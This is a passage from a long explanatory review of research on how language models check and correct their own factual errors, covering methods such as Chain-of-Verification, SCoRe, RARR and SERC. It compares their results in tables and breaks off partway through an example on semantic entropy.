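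A more detailed comparison supports the idea that successful revision depends on being able to check an answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated each kind of problem in a reasoning test for how easily a solver could verify an answer. The average gain from revision was higher for problems that were easier to check (correlation 0.65) and for those that required more reasoning (correlation 0.54), though the models' ratings are only approximate. A trivia question scores low on both counts, since the model can do little except judge whether the answer fits what it has stored.

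A model can revise only the answers that seem likely to benefit, instead of all of them. Zhang trained classifiers to choose these answers using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen 2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected ones raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder on a test of causal reasoning, using the classifier did not improve on the first answers' 56.1%, although revising every answer would have reached 83.7%. These results are provisional because Zhang could not confirm that every classifier was tested on questions kept separate from its training data, and checked the original records of first and revised answers for only two of the 82 combinations.

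## Checking claims in a fresh context and training models to revise

If rereading a wrong answer leads a model to repeat it, one remedy is to hide the answer while the model checks the facts. Another is to train the model to notice and correct its own mistakes. Neither remedy gives the model new information at the time it answers.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, developed a method in which one model carries out four steps:

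1. **Draft:** It answers the question as usual.
2. **Plan:** It writes questions that would test the claims in the draft.
3. **Check:** It answers those questions.
4. **Revise:** It rewrites the draft using the answers.

In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then generates a question about each person's birthplace and correctly answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg, so the revised list keeps Trump and drops the other two.

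The method's variants differ in what the model has in its context while it answers the checking questions. The table gives the share of list entries or claims that were correct for Llama 65B, an open model from 2023.

| Method | People by profession and birthplace | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Checks with the draft visible | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
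| Draft hidden, questions answered together | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Draft hidden, each question answered alone | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tests, by 3 to 7 percentage points. On the first test and on biographies, the checks had already brought a larger gain with the draft in view than hiding it added, so much of the benefit comes from asking about each claim separately. Each list test has only about 55 questions, too few to tell which of the two hidden-draft variants is better.

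The method improves lists mainly by deleting entries. In the best result on people and birthplaces, the average list went from 2.95 false names to 0.68, but also from 0.59 correct names to 0.38. Biographies lost a smaller share of their true claims. When the model also compared each claim with its check in a separate prompt, accuracy rose to 71.4%. The published averages imply that false claims per biography fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while true ones fell from 9.3 to 8.8.

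Only about 17% of the names in the draft lists were right, yet the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. This is good evidence that the model had knowledge it didn't use in the draft, but weaker evidence that the draft's context suppressed that knowledge, because the checking questions name the person and are therefore easier, as with the senators.

A checking question also works better if it doesn't contain the claim. ChatGPT correctly gave the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida's birthday as 29 July 1957, but agreed when asked whether he was born on 27 July. On the Wikipedia categories, checking with open questions led to 22% accuracy, compared with 19% for yes-or-no questions. Open questions avoid both this bias towards agreeing and the bias towards "no" that the models in the snowballing experiments may have had.

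### When the check is another guess

Suppose the draft states that the invented chemist Edda Korvald took her doctorate at Oslo, and the model has never learned where she studied. When asked separately where she took it, the model may answer Copenhagen. The cautious revision is then to delete the claim rather than replace Oslo with Copenhagen. If the model guesses Oslo again, the check appears to confirm the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of such false confirmation in specialised fields such as engineering.

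The revision prompt may make the problem worse. Dhuliawala and colleagues told the model that the checking answers came from "another source", when they came from the same model, so a repeated guess would look like independent support.

Their results for rare facts fit this explanation. PerplexityAI, which searches the web, was more accurate than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts but less accurate on more common ones. News is also hard because a model may have learned nothing about the events. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) used the method to repair false summaries. An automatic grader gave the repaired summaries 45 out of 100 for factuality when GPT-4o mini relied on its own knowledge, and 63 when the model had the original article.

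### Contradictions between two answers

A model can also look for claims that change when it writes them a second time. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, did this one sentence at a time. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955 in the United States. The researchers gave ChatGPT the text before that sentence and asked for a new sentence about his birth, and it wrote that he was born in 1960. A model then compared the two sentences, found the contradiction, and removed the date but kept the country.

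When two statements really contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction doesn't show whether either is true. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both statements were false. Deleting the disputed detail is therefore safer than choosing between the two versions.

The check found contradictions in 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, and the repairs removed 89.5% of those contradictions. The number of sentences without a contradiction stayed about the same, but some of those sentences may still be false. The process also uses up to 90 times as many tokens as writing the original text.

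Errors that the model repeats consistently escape this check, as Mündler and colleagues acknowledge. If a model gives each possible answer i with probability pᵢ, then two independent samples agree with probability:

P(agree) = Σ pᵢ²

If the model spreads its guesses about Korvald's university evenly over ten cities, two guesses agree 10% of the time. If her surname leads it to guess Oslo 80% of the time and ten other cities 2% of the time each, two guesses agree 64% of the time, although the model has no more information about her. Agreement measures how concentrated the guesses are, and a strong association can concentrate them on a wrong answer.

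Mündler and colleagues also sample both versions of a sentence from the same preceding text, so an error in that text can lead to the same false detail in both. A check in a fresh context might catch that detail.

### Why models rarely take back a wrong answer

Separate checks are necessary partly because ordinary models seldom correct themselves unprompted. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) took three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and collected wrong answers that each model contradicted when questioned separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York but correctly say she was born in Chicago when asked directly. Yang and Jia then put the wrong answer back into the model's reply and let the model continue.

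The models withdrew 11% to 26% of these answers on questions about professions and birthplaces, and 1.5% to 15% on questions that asked them to name a celebrity's child. The answers they withdrew were usually wrong.

Tsui's experiments with "Wait" suggested that a model may miss an error because it stops writing too soon, but that explains only part of the problem here. Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after its answer in 74% of the birthplace cases. Qwen 2.5 7B almost never stopped there, yet it withdrew only 11% of its wrong answers.

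Yang and Jia found a better explanation in the models' internal activity. A probe trained on other true and false answers was poor at identifying which of these answers were wrong, but much better at predicting which ones the model would withdraw. So while writing, the model often represented a wrong answer much like a true one, even though it could reject that answer in another context.

To test whether internal activity causes models to withdraw answers, researchers shifted the activity at the answer's last token towards the pattern for false statements. The models then withdrew more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones, so the result is evidence about the mechanism but not a usable remedy. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) was more selective. Models trained to withdraw wrong answers and keep right ones did so more accurately on similar questions, and their internal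 activity became a better indicator of whether an answer was true.

### Training on second attempts

Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections is less effective for mathematics. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried it with Gemini 1.5 Flash and found two problems. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones and was worse at correcting them. It also became too cautious, often leaving its first answer unchanged. Standard reinforcement learning on the second attempt led to similar caution. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the fact that, under this kind of training, a model can score as well by giving a good first answer and keeping it as by correcting a mistake.

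Their alternative, SCoRe, is a form of reinforcement learning designed to avoid this. The model makes two attempts at each problem, and an automatic checker with access to the right answer scores both. In the first stage, training rewards good second attempts but keeps first attempts close to the original model's, so the two don't become copies of each other. The second stage rewards both attempts and gives the second one a bonus:

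bonus = α × (second score − first score)

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and α is 2. A second attempt that corrects a wrong answer earns 3, one that keeps a right answer earns 1, and one that changes a right answer to a wrong one loses 2. The table gives the results as percentages of all test problems.

| Training | Right at first | Right after revision | Repaired | Spoiled |
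|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before SCoRe training, revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points, but afterward it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Nearly all of this improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, since it corrected only slightly more wrong answers than before. A model trained by reinforcement learning on single attempts reached 61.8% accuracy on its first answer, only 2.6 points below the second attempt under SCoRe.

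On programming problems, SCoRe changed 15.2% of the answers from wrong to right and 3.0% from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues didn't test factual questions, where a model has fewer ways to check its work.

### Learning to backtrack

A model can also learn to correct itself partway through an answer. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a model learned this by pre-training on school mathematics solutions in which a correction immediately follows each wrong step. The study reports that, within limits, more mistakes in this text led to better results, and that there was no need to stop the model from learning to predict the wrong steps. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind in which accuracy on hard problems rose from 78% to 94%. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) instead trains a model to write a special marker when its reasoning has gone wrong.

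Reasoning models often reverse themselves while thinking, with phrases such as "Wait, no". In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), correct chains of thinking contained fewer reversals than incorrect ones. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for models that reason without writing text, whose accuracy was 34% higher on questions where they changed their leading answer. Hard questions may produce both more reversals and more errors, so neither comparison shows whether reversals help.

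### Longer reasoning on factual questions

Comparing answers to the same questions with and without thinking is more informative. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for Qwen3 models on TriviaQA. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Parameters | Right without thinking | Repaired by thinking | Spoiled by thinking | Right with thinking |
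|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 31.6 |
| 4B | 39.8 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 46.1 |
| 8B | 52.2 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 56.4 |
| 14B | 59.1 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 62.8 |
| 32B | 61.2 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 65.1 |

Thinking helped every model overall, as expected if it aids recall. But the 8B model lost about one in seven of the answers it had got right without thinking. In these cases, the thinking often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "but I'm getting confused". These errors fit the context account, because the model could give the right answer without the intermediate text. Some answers would probably also have changed if the model had answered twice in the same mode, so the table may overstate both effects.

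More thinking adds little once a model is already thinking. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied the amount of thinking in 14 models without search. For most models, accuracy didn't rise consistently, and false answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of false answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

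Most of the new errors came from attempting more questions. With gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined when it thought less. In one case, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after inventing support, and its answer was wrong. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers with more thinking, but 93% of the errors it avoided on SimpleQA became refusals rather than correct answers.

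Zhao and colleagues call the growing certainty "confirmation bias." They also report that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through its thinking at low effort and 17% at high effort. But the high-effort thinking was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answers probably appeared later in absolute terms.

Reasoning doesn't always increase errors. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, reasoning models hallucinated more than others, but gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. Training matters too. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that fine-tuning for reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 63.2% to 47.2%, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only about one percentage point. Some models repeated the same flawed thought until they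 reached their length limit, even though they had stored the fact.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on what a model can gain from more computation alone. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and the trained model holds an amount of information I about which one is right. Then, however long it thinks and however many samples it draws:

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

Here the error rate counts refusals to answer as errors. If the model has no information about a birthday, I is 0 and m is 365, so the error rate is at least 88%. The actual rate for random guesses is 99.7%.

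If a model reliably gives more right answers than guessing would, without outside help, it must already have had usable information about the questions. But failing to do so doesn't show that the information was missing. The model may have failed to recall it, or a stronger association may have produced the same wrong answer each time.

A fall in false statements is weaker evidence that a model had stored the facts than a rise in correct answers is. A model that never stored a fact can still avoid an error by declining to answer, and a contradiction check can remove its guess just because a second guess was different.

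### When training reinforces false claims

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only the final answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that this increases false statements within the reasoning. If the answer is right, training also reinforces any false claims the model made while reasoning, including claims it took back.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models remember false claims from reasoning that ended in a right answer. They trained six open models on factual questions and extracted these claims. In an invented example, a model first places Mount Everest in Arizona, then corrects itself. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question and tracked how often the model chose the false claim as training continued.

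The rate rose by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 for false claims the models had made about questions outside the training set. On trivia questions, it rose almost as much for claims the model had retracted as for claims it had let stand. The effect was strongest for the hardest questions. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, learning to predict wrong steps did no apparent harm. A wrong step in one problem is usually irrelevant to the next, but a model can reuse a false statement about Everest to answer a later question.

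The size of the effect in ordinary use is unclear. All the options in the main test were false, so it measured which falsehood a model preferred, not whether it would choose the falsehood over the truth. In a second version, the correct option was "None of the above", and the models chose it 7.2 points less often after training had reinforced the claim. This is better evidence of harm, but it still doesn't measure what the models would write in a normal answer.

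Changing how training rewards answers may reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues put answers with and without thinking in the same training group and score each against the group's average. Suppose direct answers to a question are right 80% of the time and answers after thinking are right 40% of the time. A right answer scores 60 points above average in a group containing only answers after thinking, but 40 points above average in an evenly mixed group. Training therefore reinforces thinking less when direct answers are more accurate. Wang and colleagues report better factual reliability on six tests without a loss of mathematical ability.

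*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewards long answers for accuracy, detail and relevance together, so a model can't score well by writing almost nothing. Training with this reward lowered the model's hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points across six tests and made its answers more than 20% more detailed.

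## Correcting with retrieved knowledge

A model that never learned a fact can withdraw a false claim about it, but only luck will give it the true one. The missing-knowledge account therefore recommends retrieving documents that contain the fact. When the model has already written a draft, correction usually takes five steps:

1. Split the draft into separate claims.
2. Write a search query for each claim or group of claims.
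3. Retrieve passages and keep the most relevant.
4. Judge whether the passages support each claim, contradict it or leave it open.
5. Revise the contradicted claims, and keep or delete the open ones.

Only the third step brings in new information. Language models usually carry out most of the other steps, and a mistake at any step can leave the original error in place or add a new one.

### Two early methods

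*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system that could check text from any model. The system writes questions that together cover everything in the draft, rather than listing its claims. According to the draft in one example, a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes, so one question is how often the nostrils switch. The system sends each question to Google, cuts five of the resulting pages into four-sentence passages, and keeps the passage that a ranking model scores highest. In this example, the passage gives about two hours. A language model compares the answers implied by the draft and the passage, and edits the draft only if they disagree. Here it changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the other sentences unchanged.

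Human annotators then judged whether the retrieved passages fully supported each sentence. In answers to factual questions written by Google's PaLM model, RARR raised the share of supported sentences from 35% to 43% and preserved the original intent of 90% of the texts. An older editing system reached 48% but preserved the intent of only 16%, often because it cut several sentences down to one. A high share of supported sentences is easy to reach if the editor may replace the draft with text copied from the retrieved passages.

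In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) have a model answer a question, search for evidence about its answer, write a critique and answer again. The model repeats this loop up to three times, stopping early if the answer no longer changes. They also ran the loop without the search engine, so that the model had to write the "evidence" itself.

### Searching before or after writing

Many systems retrieve passages before the model writes anything, so the evidence is in the context before any mistake. But the system has only the question to search with, and the model may make claims that no passage covers. Searching after the model has written a draft gives the system specific names and dates to look up, but an error in the draft can shape the search. One draft that Gao and colleagues tested contained the claim that California produces the most peaches. A search using that sentence found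 an article with the same claim, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

Gou and colleagues compared CRITIC with ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and searching while working out its first answer. The table gives the percentage of the 500 questions in each set that ChatGPT answered correctly in early 2023. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts.

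| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no search | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Then revision without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Then revision with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| ReAct (search while answering) | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| ReAct, then revision with search | 60.4 | 75.5 | 37.9 |

Revision helped more with search than without it on all three datasets. But on TriviaQA, where the model already knew most of the answers, searching while answering lowered accuracy by 9 points. Revision with search gained only 2 points there, and it probably made many right answers wrong. When Gou and colleagues used an answer key to revise only the wrong answers, accuracy reached 80.9%. If ordinary revision corrected as many wrong answers, it corrected about 40 of the 500 and made about 29 right answers wrong.

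These models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models would make the same mistakes. The comparison is still useful because each model answered the same questions with and without evidence.

### Small models writing biographies

More recently, *SERC* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared several correction methods by having two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, write biographies and then correct them.

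Their own method, SERC, first checks that the draft is about the right person. If it isn't, the model starts again from retrieved text. Otherwise the system extracts the facts in each sentence, runs one search per sentence, and labels each fact as supported, contradicted or not found. It corrects the contradicted facts and deletes those it couldn't find. The model then rewrites each sentence from the remaining facts without seeing the original, so the old wording can't cause it to repeat the error.

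The table gives the share of claims that were correct. The numbers of true and false claims per biography are approximate because they were calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Llama: correct | Llama: true / false claims | Qwen: correct | Qwen: true / false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 59.8% | 14.3 / 9.6 | 48.5% | 10.3 / 10.9 |
| Chain-of-Verification, no search | 55.5% | 9.6 / 7.7 | 46.3% | 6.9 / 8.0 |
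| Chain-of-Verification with search | 72.7% | 12.9 / 4.8 | 74.3% | 13.0 / 4.5 |
| RARR | 80.0% | 18.4 / 4.6 | 76.5% | 16.2 / 5.0 |
| SERC | 85.7% | 15.9 / 2.7 | 81.5% | 18.4 / 4.2 |

Without search, Chain-of-Verification removed more true claims than false ones. This differs from the method's original results, which came from a much larger Llama model that could answer most of its own checking questions. With search, the same procedure removed about half or more of the false claims.

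SERC has the highest share of correct claims, but for Llama it isn't clearly better than RARR. It leaves about two fewer false claims per biography than RARR, but also about two fewer true ones, and it uses a third more tokens.

Kim, Park and colleagues also ran SERC without retrieval on 20 biographies. The share of correct claims fell slightly, from 68.3% to 67.0% for Llama and from 54.3% to 53.7% for Qwen. This sample is too small to show that correcting without retrieval is harmful, but the results show no sign that it helped.

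A correction can also leave the rest of a text inconsistent. One draft described Fernando da Costa Novaes as a Brazilian footballer. Without the check for the right person, the system found that he was an ornithologist and produced a biography of an "ornithologist and former attacking midfielder". RARR made a similar mistake with a draft that said Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. It corrected the number to four but kept the conclusion. In both cases, the correction only partly undid the snowballing, because it removed the first error but left a claim that depended on it.

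### News summaries and three search engines

Evidence from a search doesn't always improve a text. In the news-summary study, Vladika and colleagues also tested RARR and three search engines. GPT-4o mini corrected 819 summaries from a collection made by altering details in accurate summaries. The table gives the factuality scores out of 100.

| Source of evidence | Chain-of-Verification | RARR |
|---|---|---|
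| Model's own knowledge | 45 | 62 |
| DuckDuckGo snippets | 42 | 49 |
| Google snippets | 50 | 56 |
| Bing snippets | 46 | 60 |
| Original article | 63 | 67 |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that effective correction needs external search, but the factuality scores only partly support this. Google and Bing improved Chain-of-Verification's scores slightly, but RARR scored lower with every search engine than without one. The results for search were better on other measures. RARR's overall quality score rose from 65 to 69 with Bing snippets, and a separate model found fewer contradictions between the corrected summaries and the human-written ones.

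RARR may have scored well without search partly because the altered details were often implausible. In one summary, police had arrested the founder of a "triumphant" start-up for fraud as part of a scheme to "sell" the "thriving" company. Guessing that something is wrong there requires no knowledge of the events.

Search results also brought in unrelated material. When RARR used passages from full web pages instead of snippets, its factuality score fell to 50 or 51, and many more of its summaries neither agreed nor disagreed with the reference. With Bing snippets, Chain-of-Verification wrote that the start-up's chief executive had been arrested, then that there was no information about his arrest. Both methods worked best with the original article, but in practice it is often unclear which article is needed.

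### Finding a page and reading it

Current search agents choose their own queries and which pages to open. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested where this process fails. They used hard questions that require several facts, together with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents in which human annotators had marked the pages containing the answers.

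Pagadala and colleagues let two open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano, search up to 20 times per question. On 100 questions, Qwen answered 29% correctly and Nemotron 13%. When the prompt instead included passages containing the answer, and the models did no searching, they answered 94% and 73% correctly. The two tests used different questions and scoring, but such a large gap suggests that the searching models mostly failed before they had the evidence.

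Better search results may not make agents much more accurate. Returning 20 search results instead of five raised the share of answer pages found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than 5 points either way. In another test, on about 25 questions, the researchers placed a page with the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in fewer than half of the runs.

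Putting the decisive passage in the prompt at the start worked better. It raised Qwen's accuracy by 51 points and Nemotron's by 22, compared with a passage that didn't settle the question. Nemotron gained less mainly because in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached the limit, even though the passage was already in its context, and never gave an answer. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct.

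### Passages that don't answer the question

A search may also return text on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can apply the test without knowing the right answer, but a passage with a false answer also counts as sufficient. When Gemini 1.5 Pro classified contexts as sufficient or insufficient, it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples.

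Joren and colleagues found that models were less likely to decline to answer when they had passages to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's only from 34% to 31%. Some of this drop is desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer. But when the passages didn't contain enough information, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

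The models also gave the right answer in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context, so always abstaining in such cases would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

The tendency to answer anyway varies widely among newer models. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that were probably on topic but contained neither the right answer nor the model's earlier wrong one. Gemma 4 31B abstained 58% of the time, Qwen3.5 42%, gpt-oss-120b 32%, and Nemotron less than 1%. Each model was tested only on questions it had already answered wrongly without help, so every abstention avoided a likely error.

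Error rates with and without search are also hard to compare because search can change how often a model abstains. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions and gives both more right and more wrong answers. A fair comparison therefore has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested an explicit instruction to abstain on small models, using 1,000 questions with five passages each. In the misleading version, the experimenters replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, and the other four passages contained no answer. The instruction worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that the passages only partly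 answer.

This is to be expected if the model checks only whether the passages contain an answer. It can tell that an answer is missing from the passages alone, but to reject a false answer it needs either a conflicting passage or its own knowledge. When the search was done because the model lacks that knowledge, its knowledge can't be relied on to catch the error.

Irrelevant passages can cause errors even when they are true. RARR changed a correct statement that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC because it found a page promoting the show on MeTV, which airs repeats. Corrective RAG (2024) grades passages before the model reads them to try to prevent such errors. It filters irrelevant text out of the good passages, discards the bad ones, and can run another search if needed.

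Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the method with free components and tested it on 1,385 PopQA questions about obscure subjects. Accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 51.4% when the model used the top passage, a small difference from a single run. When the grader approved at least one passage, the model answered 78% of questions correctly, but those may also have been easier questions. On questions about a person's religion, the grader usually approved a passage, yet only 5% of answers were right. An analysis of nine examples suggests that the grader relied mainly on matching names, so it could approve a page about the right person that didn't mention religion.

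### Claims that the cited source doesn't support

A model can also read a good passage and still write something that isn't in it. Gao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models with retrieval ignored the retrieved documents, contradicted them or added information from outside them. RARR reduced the problem, but after revision, more than half of the sentences in PaLM's factual answers still lacked full support from the passages it listed as evidence.

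Part of the reason is that RARR tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence either way. Some of these claims need no source, but others are hallucinations. Gao and colleagues warn that readers may assume the listed sources support the whole text. SERC avoids this by deleting any claim it can't find evidence for, but this also removes some true claims.

Support from a source also isn't the same as truth. The older article on peaches fully supported the claim about California.

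### How models weigh evidence against their own answer

If a retrieved passage disagrees with what a model would otherwise write, the model has to give some weight to each. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured these weights in 12 open models, mostly on arithmetic and science problems in which a user or software tool proposed an answer. Their results may therefore not carry over exactly to retrieved documents.

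They describe the effect of a proposed answer by how it changes the odds between two candidates. In simplified form:

final odds = (initial odds)ʷ × effect of the evidence

The exponent w is the weight on the model's prior. Under Bayes' rule w is 1, but in nine models tested on arithmetic it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so all nine gave their prior too little weight.

Suppose a model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, and its initial odds are nine to one for the correct answer, 127, over 137. A faulty calculator then reports 137. If this report multiplies the odds of 137 against 127 by five, the odds in favour of 127 should fall to 9/5, or 1.8 to one. With w at 0.4, the odds instead fall to 9⁰·⁴/5, or about 0.48 to one, and the model switches to the wrong answer.

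Models gave their initial opinion less weight when the answer came from a tool than when it came from a user. They also accepted a wrong answer more readily if they already leaned towards it. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when someone else proposed it, but comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. A web page that repeats a common misconception may therefore be especially harmful, because the model may have learned the same misconception in training.

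Evidence that helps a model on one question can hurt it on another. On problems that a model almost never solved alone, seeing a proposed answer that was wrong but close raised its success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because the proposal narrowed the range of possible answers. On problems that it usually solved, a similar proposal cut its success rate from 76% to 22%.

Kawada and Kellis also found that models often failed to act on their own checks. In logic puzzles, they adopted 93–100% of the proposed solutions that they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them separately. This is a reason to have a program enforce the verdict, as RARR does by running the editor only after it finds a disagreement.

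Pagadala and colleagues found that a model can keep its own wrong answer despite good evidence, which looks like the opposite problem. They gave each model passages containing the right answer to a question it had got wrong. In some versions, the conversation also included the model's earlier wrong answer, stated confidently, or a user who insisted on that answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, some of them calculated from the published changes.

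| Model | No earlier answer shown | Model's confident wrong answer shown | User insists on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

When given the evidence, three of the four models almost always dropped their own error, but Nemotron often kept its error. When a user insisted, gpt-oss-120b declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. Asking a model to confirm something makes a refusal more likely, so the request itself may explain that result as much as the user's insistence does.

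The two studies are compatible. In the first, the model's preferred answer exists only as probabilities, which text in the prompt easily outweighs. In the second, the wrong answer is already in the prompt, so the retrieved passages have less of an advantage over it. For a model like Nemotron, this favours searching in a new session, or rewriting from the corrected facts as SERC does, over adding documents to a conversation that already contains the mistake.

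### Why success with a document doesn't prove that the fact was missing

A document can help a model that has already stored the fact, so a model that was wrong without the document and right with it didn't necessarily lack the fact.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. In 30 cases it never learned the fact, in 50 it failed to recall it, and in 20 something in the context misled it. If retrieved documents correct 90% of each kind, retrieval fixes 90 errors, but the model lacked the fact in only 27 of them. Retrieval would also fix 90 errors at that rate if the model had lacked the fact in all 100 cases.

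A passage may prompt the model to recall the fact, much as the opening of a Wikipedia article does in the WikiProfile test. In an example from Joren and colleagues, the question asks about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* and her role in the series *Married... with Children*. The passage lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to supply the role from memory to answer correctly. Joren and colleagues found many correct answers with insufficient context, even after removing the questions that a model could answer without any passage. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, particularly on yes-or-no questions, but others would come from stored facts that the model recalled only after reading something related.

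A document can also overcome a misleading association. In Hu and colleagues' test, the scientists' profiles did this for models that had often already learned the relevant facts.

The comparisons with and without search have the same limitation. SERC's results fit the missing-knowledge account well, since small models probably lack many biographical facts and correction without search didn't help them. But the results would look the same if the models had stored the facts and couldn't recall them while drafting or checking.

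A better test adds a related passage that lacks the answer. If the model then reliably answers correctly, it probably had the fact or could infer it. Pagadala and colleagues tested such passages against ones that contained the answer. The passages with the answer did far better, by 69 to 96 percentage points when the prompt also included a hedged version of the model's earlier error. So on those questions, a related passage was rarely enough to produce the right answer.

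That still doesn't prove the facts were missing, because the models might have recalled them after a different cue or with more thinking. A correct answer after reading the true passage also doesn't show that the model recognised the fact. In the experiments with planted falsehoods, many models repeated a false sentence from the prompt almost as readily as a true one, so the model may only be repeating the passage.

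## Deciding when the model alone is enough

When a system chooses whether to think longer, check the answer in a new session, search or abstain, it has no direct measure of whether the model's answer is right, let alone why it might be wrong. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the model gives the same answer each time it is asked.

### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word for word doesn't work, because "Oslo" and "She studied at the University of Oslo" look different but mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured variation in meaning instead. Their method has three steps:

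1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if a language model judges that each implies the other.
3. Calculate how widely the answers spread across the groups.

The measure of spread is:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c. When a model's token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

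Suppose a model answers ten times where the invented chemist Edda Korvald took her doctorate. Five answers are Oslo, three are Copenhagen and two are Uppsala. Then:

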